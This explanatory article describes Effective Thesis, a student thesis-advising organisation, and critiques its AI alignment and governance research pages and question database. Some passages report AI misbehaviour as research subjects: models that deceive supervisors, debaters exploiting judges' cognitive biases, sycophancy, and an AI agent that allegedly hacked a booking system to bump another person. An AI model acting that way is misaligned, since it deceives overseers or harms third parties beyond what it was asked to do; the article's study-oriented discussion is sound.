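# Effective Thesis and its research directions in AI alignment and AI governance

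## What Effective Thesis is and why it stopped offering a list of topics

Effective Thesis is a small organisation that helps university students choose thesis topics relevant to large global problems, such as pandemics, poverty, the treatment of animals and the risks from artificial intelligence. David Janku (Janků in Czech) founded it in June 2017, based on an idea from Jan Kulveit and with support from the Czech Effective Altruism Association. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Most of the organisation's founders, funding and early users came from the movement.

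Students of any discipline can apply to Effective Thesis. AI is one of several causes it covers, and a popular one. Of the 79 applicants in 2019 whose interests Effective Thesis knew, 16 leaned towards technical AI safety and 13 towards AI governance. Technical AI safety overlaps heavily with AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Effective Thesis calls alignment "human-aligned artificial intelligence" on its page about the subject. AI governance is research on the laws, norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

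The organisation's history in brief:

- June 2017: Janku opens a website that lists thesis topics.
- 2018: Individual coaching replaces the list. In August the project wins an EA Grant, from a scheme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, to test the new design.
- 2019–2020: The website turns from specific topics to general research directions for each discipline.
- June and July 2021: Effective Thesis makes its first three hires. A grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then pays for about three full-time posts in all, according to Effective Thesis' *Activities and Impact Evaluation*.
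- July 2023: Joël Christoph becomes director, after six years under Janku. Christoph leaves in August 2024, the month in which the organisation dates its database of AI safety questions.
- 2025: Effective Thesis launches fellowships, in which a student applies to a project vetted in advance and develops it into a thesis with a mentor.
- 2026: The services are an eight-week Accelerator for students still choosing between topics, the fellowships, one-to-one advising and volunteer internships. In November Christine PX Tan is executive director and Janku sits on the board.

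According to the EA Forum's *Effective Thesis* entry, the project had received nearly $250,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $15,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022.

### Why theses

The plan depends on how much work goes into a thesis and on what its author does afterwards. In *Effective Thesis project review* (2018), Janku and Kulveit expected each student to spend 200 to 300 hours. Eleven students later told Effective Thesis they had spent about 600 hours on average, and the organisation now quotes 300 to 600 hours for a bachelor's or master's thesis and more than 6,000 for a PhD. Universities already require this work and supervise it, so if someone can move a student from an unimportant topic to a useful one, the resulting research requires almost no extra resources.

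The main goal in Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) is to steer whole research careers, starting with the thesis. The organisation looked for students who would become researchers anyway, expected most of them to end up in ordinary university posts, and hoped to change what they would study there. This only works if an early choice of topic lasts. The evaluation cites one study as evidence that researchers "tend not to diverge much from their initial topic choice".

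The study, *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017), measured how much physicists changed topics over their careers. It used papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1976 and 2009, with subject codes that sort physics into 67 main topics. For each of 14,715 physicists with at least 16 papers, the researchers turned the first eight papers into a list of weights, one per topic, and did the same with the last eight. They measured change as J = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. J is 0 for a physicist who worked on the same topics in the same proportions at both ends of a career, and 1 for a physicist who dropped every early topic. Someone who began on a single topic and ended by splitting their papers equally between it and a new one would score about 0.29. The share of physicists falls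 exponentially as J rises. Most changed little, and complete changes were very rare.

That is good evidence of persistence among physicists who published a fair amount and stayed in the field, but it is weaker for Effective Thesis' purposes. The sample excludes students who leave research after their thesis and those who soon move to a subject with other journals. The first eight papers can also include work published years after the thesis. And we can't infer from physicists who stay with a topic they chose whether a student would stay with one an adviser suggested.

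Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2019), in *Explore with caution*, reached a rather different conclusion from much the same data. They compared the first and last active years of about 181,000 authors, without requiring 16 papers. Many authors kept almost the same topics, but even more changed nearly all of them. Changing became more common than staying after four or five years of publishing, about the length of a PhD, and Aleta and colleagues suggest that young physicists follow their mentors' line of research until then. Most authors did stay within the same one of ten broad areas of physics. Part of the disagreement with Jia and colleagues probably comes from the method, since a single year may hold only one or two papers, and a new subject code on one of them can look like a major change of topic. Still, the results suggest that a thesis topic may not last through a career, although the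 broad area seems to.

There is a better argument for acting early, which is that moving late is expensive. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found a penalty for changing direction across fields and career stages. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that physicists who switched topics often in their first twelve years tended to publish less overall. (They also found that later generations switch more often than earlier ones did, which doesn't help the case for persistence.)

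Changing fields carries these costs even at the start of a doctorate. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to one American university and found that 38.5% were for a programme outside the field of the applicant's last degree. The average change of field was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission and, among those who enrolled, a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. A recommendation letter from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though that estimate was not statistically significant on the main measure. If it holds up, an introduction to a researcher could be worth as much to some students as a topic. By 2020, Janku had come to think that the PhD is the "lock-in point" in many disciplines, and that advice to younger students might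 be most useful if it looked ahead to the PhD.

### The first design

Effective Thesis involved little advice in 2017. Janku and Kulveit asked research organisations within effective altruism for questions they wanted answered. To keep the work useful to them and the students motivated, the organisations also agreed to consult with students who took up their topics. A small team with many volunteers built a website that explained why some problems matter more than others and let visitors filter the topics by discipline and interest. Each topic had a profile with a description, the reason it was important and some sources to start from. Students picked a topic and took it back to their university, where a supervisor would advise on the thesis and a committee would mark it as usual.

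After almost a year the project had 12 students. Janku and Kulveit divided the £5,400 budget by that number to get roughly £450 for each change of direction. This estimate is generous because only two students had finished, so nobody yet knew how many had changed direction, and because it leaves out the team's 1,500 hours of work, or 125 hours per student. In return, Janku and Kulveit expected 2,400 to 3,600 hours of student research.

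Both finished theses were on AI safety, and both students were looking for jobs in the field. In interviews, they said the project had shown them that they could write a dissertation on such a problem and had helped them find a sub-discipline and a question. But both had also taken advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, and had been in touch with other groups. Janku and Kulveit conceded that they couldn't tell how much the project had influenced the students' career plans.

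A Google grant allowed the project to spend up to $10,000 a month on search adverts, and a marketing company managed the account for free. The company aimed the adverts at people searching for general phrases like "thesis topic". After several months, the adverts had not brought in one student who wanted to work on a listed topic. Posts in effective altruism Facebook groups and word of mouth did better.

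Janku and Kulveit mostly blame the list. Leading research organisations had too little time to propose many topics, so coverage depended on who was willing to help. Wild animal suffering took up a large share because one organisation in that area had been cooperative. Many topics were interesting but too big for a master's thesis or even a doctorate, and suitable supervisors would be hard to find for many. Students were also poorly equipped to choose, since most had never written a dissertation and had little overview of the research.

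These faults are plausible, but they can't be confirmed from the numbers. If the adverts reached the wrong people, few would have used even a much better list.

One commenter on the review thought the list was worth reconsidering. The commenter had given students a list of topics when supervising undergraduate economics dissertations at the universities of Essex and Exeter, and said it "seemed to work well". The commenter had in mind applied topics tied to a particular dataset or measure, such as cost-effectiveness estimates, forecasts, and new analyses of data from old trials. For example, High Impact Athletes, a group that encourages athletes to donate, wanted a model of an athlete's lifetime income by sport, age, gender and ranking to help it decide whom to approach. A student could attempt this, and the group could ignore the result if it was poor. The commenter granted that such work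 might not suit people who want broad academic careers, the people Effective Thesis would later care about most.

Unlike the website, the economics list also had a supervisor who supported it and knew what an undergraduate can finish. This resolves two of the four complaints. Janku and Kulveit were already considering a similar approach, asking academics to offer topics to their own students, because most students look to their teachers for a topic first.

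### Coaching and the trouble with specific topics

They offered coaching instead. When a student applied, Janku found a coach, usually a researcher from the effective altruism community who volunteered about an hour for a single call. The coach was meant to suggest topics or directions that fitted the student's degree, interests and circumstances.

In May 2019 Effective Thesis published its first results, covering 111 applications received in five months. About a third of the applicants were people Janku could not help or whose applications were very weak. Another third stopped replying. The remaining third used the coaching and did what Janku called an impact interview, about how their plans had changed and why. They rated the project's usefulness at about 7.3 out of 10 and gave it about half the credit for their decisions about study, research or careers.

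Those ratings come from fewer than 40 people, all of whom had stayed to the end, and the man who ran the project conducted the interviews. The rise in interest is hard to attribute to coaching alone, because Janku had changed how he promoted the project at the same time. He had stopped using adverts to reach the general public and turned to effective altruism conferences and student groups, and 80,000 Hours had mentioned the project in a post. About a third of the applicants were already very involved in effective altruism.

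In the interviews, students also said that the main things they got from Effective Thesis and would not have found otherwise included specific topic ideas, initial reading, and a general direction within their discipline. When the project made little difference, the main reason was that the coach had not suggested a specific enough topic. This is puzzling because the website had offered specific topics in its first year, and only 12 students took one.

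The two results can be reconciled, because a student needs a question that is both narrow and suited to them, and neither the list nor the coaching produced many of those. The topics on the 2017 list were specific, but they weren't tailored to a student's training, supervisor or available time, which was perhaps seven months. Coaches knew something about the student, but after an hour's conversation they could often only suggest an area. Janku himself offered three possible explanations: the coaching needed a better design, coaching was the wrong tool, or supplying specific topics was too difficult. He still believed that specific topics would do more than anything else to raise the project's impact.

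For the time being, he stopped promoting specific topics and began to describe general research paths for each discipline, such as biology. A new page called Agendas collected the effective altruism community's research agendas, which are documents where a researcher or institute sets out the questions they think are most worth answering. Another page listed the finished and current theses of students the project had advised.

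A change of purpose made it easier to drop the list. When a commenter asked whether anyone had used the students' research, Janku replied that over the past year he had put less priority on the research being directly useful. He said many organisations were not ready to take this kind of help, and a thesis could take from three months to two years. He now valued the effect on students' careers and skills much more. If a thesis is mainly training, it matters less whether an organisation asked for it.

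By June 2020, the plan was that Effective Thesis would supply research directions and people with what Janku called "local knowledge", mostly PhD students and recent postdocs already working on the problem, would help narrow them down. He had a network of more than 40 such people. One philosophy undergraduate found the agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford on the website, drew a topic from it herself, and then got comments on it from a researcher at the institute. A mathematics student already knew he wanted to work on AI alignment but couldn't find a supervisor for it at his university, so his coach eventually became his supervisor.

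More applicants valued help with a specific topic in 2019 than before, which Janku counted as progress. But so many had found the project useful for other reasons that he was no longer sure they mainly needed help choosing a topic.

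## The page on AI alignment

Effective Thesis replaced its topic list with a web page for each research direction. The alignment page, *Human-aligned artificial intelligence*, gives 24 January 2023 as its last update and is still online in 2026. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in theoretical computer science and AI safety who was active in the Czech effective altruism group, wrote the original text. Jan Kirchner, Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah, Martin Soto and Dan Hendrycks gave feedback on parts of it. The page also links students to research agendas published elsewhere by many others, such as Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

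The page begins with why AI alignment matters. AI systems are becoming more general, and researchers may one day build "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could do enormous harm if it didn't act in human interests. In a 2022 survey, 48% of experts put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spends 1,000 times more on speeding up transformative AI than on reducing its risks.

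The page has suggestions for four groups of students. Computer scientists get three example problems: emergent behaviour (abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow), mechanistic interpretability and safety via debate. Mathematicians get about nine areas, most with a sentence or two of explanation and some links. Philosophers and psychologists get more actual questions, such as how closely the human motivational system is linked to intellectual ability, but most of these are quoted from other people's posts and papers.

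So the student has to do most of the narrowing. A topic fits a thesis if it has a question the student can answer in the time available, a method for answering it, and a likely supervisor at a university. Safety via debate, inferring values from behaviour and mechanistic interpretability all meet these conditions fairly well, though the page supplies little of what a student would need.

The page's links are more out of date than the research problems it describes. Its list of academic groups still includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. The page suggests ChatGPT, then two months old, as a way to see what language models can do. Some of the programmes have continued. For example, Gavenčiak was inviting applications to the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in 2026. Effective Thesis also has a second version of the page in the "articles" part of its site, with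 the same date and credits but shorter lists. That version leaves out the links to Effective Thesis' databases of supervisors and funding, which students would probably want.

### Safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so each debater learns to say whatever convinces the judge. The researchers hope this will usually be the truth, because a false claim should be harder to defend than to attack.

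*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can now make a better choice without having thought of passports themselves.

But this only works with a good enough judge. Debate should improve judges' answers if they drop a bias once someone points it out, but if they enjoy hearing the bias confirmed, training will produce debaters that confirm it. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate helps judges above a certain ability and misleads those below it. We can't learn which side of that threshold people are on by improving machine learning, so they proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge.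 The researcher then needs no background in AI. A psychologist can keep the question fixed, change one feature of the debate, and count how often judges choose the right answer.

Results on debate are mixed so far. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate between people helped judges who had only limited access to the source text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

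AI debaters have improved since then. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides and recruited 507 people across five experiments. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges in that group had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges showed no consistent gain, so they are a poor substitute for people in these experiments.

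In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to mislead the judges by exploiting first impressions, logical fallacies, jargon or length. Each of 369 judges read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side with the rewritten speeches by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but debaters trained to win would presumably find such tricks too.

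This study also shows roughly what a student would need. Liu and colleagues paid 400 judges $4.50 each for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, or at most $2,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. They split the judges among four tactics, and none of the four effects was significant on its own. With the same money, a student could assign every judge to one tactic, such as jargon, and measure its effect about as precisely as Liu and colleagues measured the average effect. The method is ordinary experimental psychology, so any psychologist who runs online experiments could supervise. Debate passes all three parts of the test if the student has some money to pay participants.

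### Inferring values from behaviour

The second problem is how an AI system could work out what people want by watching what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. The page links to "this impossibility result" without naming it. The theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) fits that description and is probably the one meant.

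Suppose a man can have cake or fruit every evening and always has cake. To explain this, an observer needs both his values and his "planner", meaning the way he gets from values to choices. At least three explanations fit:

| How he chooses | Value of cake | Value of fruit | What he eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| He picks what he values most | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| He picks what he values least | −1 | 0 | Cake |
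| He picks cake whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Cake |

A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to find both p and R. Watching for another year doesn't help, because every explanation predicts cake every time. An AI system trying to help this man would bring him cake if the first explanation were right and take it away if the second were.

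Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a full description of that behaviour. The explanations in the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account, in which he likes cake, also wants to be healthy and has limited willpower, is more complex. Reversing both the values and the planner in the sensible account takes only two minus signs, and gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about as simple, but in which he wants the opposite of everything.

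A technical caveat is that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In practice, an observer has to bring in assumptions about how people go wrong. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on who is being irrational.

The theorem leaves little for a student to do, but a good related question is how wrong the assumptions can be before the inferred values are badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) works out which errors the most common models of behaviour can tolerate. It is an Oxford doctoral thesis, supervised by Alessandro Abate with funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, and most of it had already appeared in five papers. A master's student would need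 a much smaller project. They could simulate a person with known values and one known bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, then infer the values with a standard algorithm that assumes rational choice with random mistakes, and measure the error. A reinforcement learning researcher who doesn't work on alignment could supervise this.

The question still matters for current systems. Companies train language models on human ratings of their answers, and *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that this method assumes the ratings match what people want, apart from random noise. One of the agenda's open questions is how much harm errors in such assumptions cause.

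### Mechanistic interpretability

Neural networks learn from data, so nobody writes down the procedure they end up using. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the network's internal computations. This could matter for alignment because a system with good goals may behave identically to one that has learned to deceive its supervisors, and researchers might be able to tell them apart by looking inside.

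The alignment page has only a line or two on this and a link. A month after its last update, Nanda wrote a separate page, Effective Thesis' *Mechanistic interpretability*, which is much more useful. (The "articles" version of it is nearly the same.) It has five research areas, each with a finished paper as an example:

- Reverse-engineering very small language models, some with a single layer.
- Finding the part of a real language model that does one job. Researchers at Redwood Research found 25 components in GPT-2 Small that work out who receives something in a sentence, so that "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" continues with "Ann".
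- Understanding superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.
- Reverse-engineering networks trained on simple algorithms.
- Studying image models. OpenAI researchers understood one set of curve-detecting neurons well enough to write replacements by hand.

Nanda's own example is a network that learned modular addition, which is how hours add on a clock (10 plus 4 is 2). Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers roughly as angles on a circle and adds them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This is a good model for a thesis because the network is small, the student knows the right answer to every sum, and the student can use a proposed explanation to predict what will happen if part of the network is changed.

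Nanda also links to a list of *200 Concrete Open Problems* and says that many of them could be good theses. It resembles the kind of list Effective Thesis had given up in 2018, but one researcher wrote it for a field he knew well and explained how to get started. In 2025 Nanda advised newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics and then try practice projects of one to five days, which would leave most of a thesis year for the main research question.

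Supervisors are probably easier to find than they were in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and King's College London as well as at AI companies. The Technical University of Munich's *Open Thesis Topic* offers students a project that combines interpretability with methods for building prior knowledge, such as physical laws, into a model.

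The questions now also cover newer models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. *MATS Applications*, a set of project ideas for applicants to a mentoring programme, asks whether that reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer. One suggested test is to edit a step that looks essential and see what happens. A student could do this with one model and one type of problem.

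### Entries that name a whole theory

Other entries are much harder to use. The mathematics list includes infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and predictive processing, each a body of theory. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when the world may be more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can represent. It is part of a wider programme that Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

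A student who picks this entry has to learn the theory before they can tell which of its questions are open, and then find a supervisor willing to learn some of it too. A strong mathematics student could do well if Kosoy or a collaborator gave them one unproved statement to work on. But the student would then depend on that researcher for the question, the method and much of the supervision, and would have got only a name from the page. Janku's later plan to have researchers with "local knowledge" narrow down the directions makes most sense for entries like this.

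### Which projects still add something

A student considering some alignment projects now has to ask whether AI could do the work in an afternoon. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten known problems to teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on open models of about two to seven billion parameters, with roughly 30 minutes on one GPU for each attempt.

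Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark as (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline), so going from 60 to 80 out of 100 counts as 0.5. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the method fails to improve on any one benchmark. They rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

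For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents outperformed the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers attempted, taking 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130 in model fees over that time, excluding GPU costs. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

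The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A master's student has at least 300 hours and can revise as often as they like. But the agents can revise too, and half an hour on one GPU is the kind of small experiment a student can afford. A thesis that proposes a new way to reduce sycophancy in a small model, and measures success on public benchmarks, would now teach the student a good deal but probably add little to the field.

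Students have more room to contribute by deciding what to measure. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise, so good automated work depends on having several good tests. New and rare failures don't have any tests yet. A student could take a few transcripts of a newly noticed failure and build a test that reliably triggers it without the model recognising it as a test. Chen and colleagues suggest automating this as well, so students may not have this opportunity for long.

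Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, and that automated work could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. Those errors would lead to false confidence that a system is safe. This supports the case for human scrutiny, though a student on a first research project may not be best placed to provide it.

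Students are better placed to contribute where the missing evidence is about people. A student could measure how far people agree on when a choice is irrational. Inferring people's values requires assumptions of this kind, which can't be drawn from behaviour alone. Debate experiments also need evidence from people. AI systems can write the debates and could help design the study and analyse the results, but humans have to judge the debates.

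## AI governance questions, the 2024 database and the fellowship projects

Effective Thesis gives students more ready-made questions on AI governance than on alignment. Its *Governance of artificial intelligence*, last revised on 8 November 2023, has about 30 entries for nine groups of disciplines, from law and history to marketing. Nearly all are quotations from twelve research agendas and lists of questions that other people had published, including one by Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and others by 80,000 Hours and the Center for a New American Security.

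The people who wrote the questions on the page did not necessarily advise Effective Thesis. The organisation thanks Rick Korzekwa, Jenny Xiao and Lennart Heim for feedback on an earlier version. The November revision added an American executive order and an international declaration on AI to the introduction, both then less than two weeks old. The questions are older, and some date from 2017.

The questions also vary widely in size. Under history, Dafoe asks whether great powers would ever give up enough power to a global inspection agency, and how to build a government that won't slide into totalitarianism. Those questions are too large for a thesis, but Dafoe also mentions a case that a student could manage, the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi later wrote a paper on the plan, which Effective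 Thesis lists as an example.

Some of the quotations lost context when they were copied. One starts with the reasons why computing power is a promising target for governance, then skips, after an ellipsis, to whether governments should set up "such funds", without identifying the funds. Psychologists and sociologists get an identically worded question about how AI researchers think about the risks of very advanced AI. A psychologist might study this with a survey experiment and a sociologist with months of interviews in a laboratory, but they have to work out these approaches themselves.

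As with alignment, the "articles" part of the Effective Thesis site has a second version, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, with the same date and reviewers but none of the thesis questions.

### Zaidi's question about nuclear strategists

Zaidi's question is one of the better ones on the page, but it lost much when someone copied it. It first appeared in Anderljung and Carlier's *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021), a list of suggestions from people at GovAI. Zaidi asked what kinds of experts advised the United States on nuclear strategy from 1945 to the end of the 1950s, how they affected policy, and how they could have had more influence.

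Zaidi thought the question mattered because, if the strategists had little effect on nuclear policy, people who hope to influence AI policy should probably expect less influence too. Zaidi said published sources would be almost enough for the research. These are histories of nuclear strategy, studies of individual strategists and their organisations, and personal accounts. Zaidi added that this literature is scattered, so connecting it would be a contribution in itself. Zaidi named eleven people to look into, including Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, and called the think tank RAND the key organisation.

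This is close to a thesis proposal. A master's student would still have to narrow it, perhaps to one strategist and one decision, but any historian of the Cold War could supervise it. The lesson for AI is the weakest part. Historians remember these strategists partly because they were influential, so studying them could make experts look more influential than they usually are. The strategists also advised a government that controlled its country's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

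Effective Thesis reproduced Zaidi's three questions and a sentence introducing them on its governance page. It left out the reason for asking them and the advice on sources, so students have to open the original list to find both.

### The question database

Zaidi's question also appears in Effective Thesis' *AI Safety research questions database*, an online table dated 20 August 2024. The description there is longer and includes the argument that a detailed case study would show how technical experts influence policy. The record lists Anderljung, Carlier and Zaidi together, so it is unclear who wrote the question and who compiled the list.

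The table's columns include the question, discipline, source, description, funding, degree level, location and research support. Effective Thesis filled in the practical columns almost identically for every question, listing funding as "Possibly, please contact us" and the degree level as undergraduate or less, master's and PhD. These entries do little to help students judge whether a topic suits them, a problem the 2017 topic list also had.

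That can't be right for every question. When Anderljung and Carlier published their list, they said that some ideas would take a few months and others a PhD or several years. Effective Thesis copied one of their questions, about how Chinese policymakers view the stability of their nuclear deterrent, and the database lists it as suitable for undergraduates. Answering it requires Chinese-language sources, and Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the question, quotes an expert who calls it "a really tough research area".

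The total of 93 records is a poor guide to the number of questions. One record is a notice that the database is a prototype, and a few contain no question. One idea, about how AI companies have governed themselves, takes up five records, while Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in interpretability takes up one. Despite its name, the database is mostly about governance, and only three records are purely technical.

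More than 30 records have the words "See authors" in place of a description. Many of these just repeat the title of a finished work:

- "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" is the title of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who gives an answer in it.
- "Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" is the subtitle of a 2021 paper that introduced a test called TruthfulQA, so somebody has already done the measuring.
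- "Creating overviews of Frontier AI Regulation for Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" is the title of a 2023 paper with a few words added.

Students could use these as a reading list. To get a thesis question, they would have to read the paper and find something it left open.

#### Who wrote the entries

Effective Thesis copied many of the records from other sources. Besides those from Anderljung and Carlier's list, 13 appear to come from the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, whose lead author was Anderljung. In one record, a sentence is split across two columns, so the question ends with "would be in" and the description begins with "different jurisdictions". Five records under the name of the Institute for Law & AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project, share one description, which starts with "See web link" and explains what each section of the linked page contains.

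It's harder to tell whether Elizabeth Seger (open-source AI), Ben Bucknall (auditing), Ben Harack (international relations) and Lewis Hammond (mainly AI agents) wrote their records for Effective Thesis. Bucknall proposes a follow-up to "my previous report" and Hammond writes "I would be interested to know", as if they were addressing Effective Thesis' students. But records copied from the 2021 list also use the first person, so this is weak evidence. Two of Hammond's records begin with "Related to the above", which makes sense in a continuous document but not in a table that users can sort, so Hammond probably wrote them as one list, either for Effective Thesis or for somebody else.

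Effective Thesis' own descriptions of the project fit both possibilities. In its appeal for funding, Effective Thesis said the database "aggregates" questions. Its *Research Questions databases* presents the database as an early beta version and invites readers to suggest more questions.

#### Liability when several AI systems cause harm

Hammond's record on legal liability is much more useful than a title alone. Hammond asks which developers should be liable when something goes wrong because several AI systems interacted and no single system is to blame. For example, two companies' trading agents might react to each other until a price collapses, even though each works as its developer intended. Hammond adds that the same problem can arise within one system if one developer supplies the training data and another builds the model.

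A law student could work out how one country's courts would decide an invented case like this. The method is ordinary legal analysis, and a specialist in negligence or product liability could supervise.

The question has become more pressing since 2024. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes liability problems with AI agents as common but "not sufficiently analyzed". In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported on an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. That incident involved only one agent, so Hammond's case would be harder.

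It may be harder mainly because of the evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. An AI system isn't a legal person, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. But a court can't divide responsibility between them if nobody can show what each agent did. Srinivasan (2026), a master's student in law at the time, points out that exchanges between agents are typically not logged and hard to reconstruct.

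Engineers are working on this. The American standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with agent identity as a priority, and the software project OpenTelemetry has published conventions for recording what agents do. A student could check whether records kept under these conventions would be enough to prove who caused the harm in Hammond's case. This question is narrower than Hammond's and would have been difficult to ask in 2024.

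### Questions that events have changed

Other questions are more dated. On the governance page, 80,000 Hours asks how likely AI is to find vulnerabilities in computer systems cheaply, reliably and more skilfully than humans. It also asks what signs to watch for and how governments and others could limit the damage.

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but that still comes to about 1,400 flaws.

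The part about limiting the damage is now a better thesis question because there is data to study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as sent to the software's maintainers. A student could examine which flaws maintainers fix first and what delays the rest.

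#### Californian law

Four database records are about a possible "California effect", in which strict Californian rules spread to other places. Anderljung and Carlier give the example of environmental standards for cars, where companies often found it cheaper to make one car that met California's rules than to run two production lines. Other governments can also copy the law itself. In 2021 the evidence for AI consisted mostly of Californian laws on privacy, bots and facial recognition.

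California and New York now provide a much closer test. In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, with agreed changes that made it more like California's.

This looks like a California effect, although New York's legislature passed its bill in June, before California's became law. A student could compare the June text with the final one and interview the people who negotiated the changes, to find out how much of the change came from California's example and how much from lobbying by companies that wanted a single standard. The federal government may also limit the effect. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, the same month New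 York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

The comparison with cars doesn't work very well for these laws. A carmaker might need a second production line to sell a different version outside California, but a safety framework published for California is already available to everyone. The question of whether a company would make two versions would suit a law that changes how a model behaves.

#### Benchmarks for software engineering

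Another record contains the proposal "Developing benchmarks to test whether AI systems are able to complete software engineering tasks". A week before the date on the database, OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had checked. It became a standard benchmark, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

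So the field still needs new benchmarks, even though the obvious one has already been built and is now out of date. Building one that challenges the best models is probably too much for a master's student. A more realistic project would be to audit a current benchmark by taking 50 of its problems, collecting several correct solutions to each, and counting how often the automatic tests reject them.

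### The fellowship projects

Students using the database have to find out what has changed on their own, whereas students in the fellowships have a mentor who should know.

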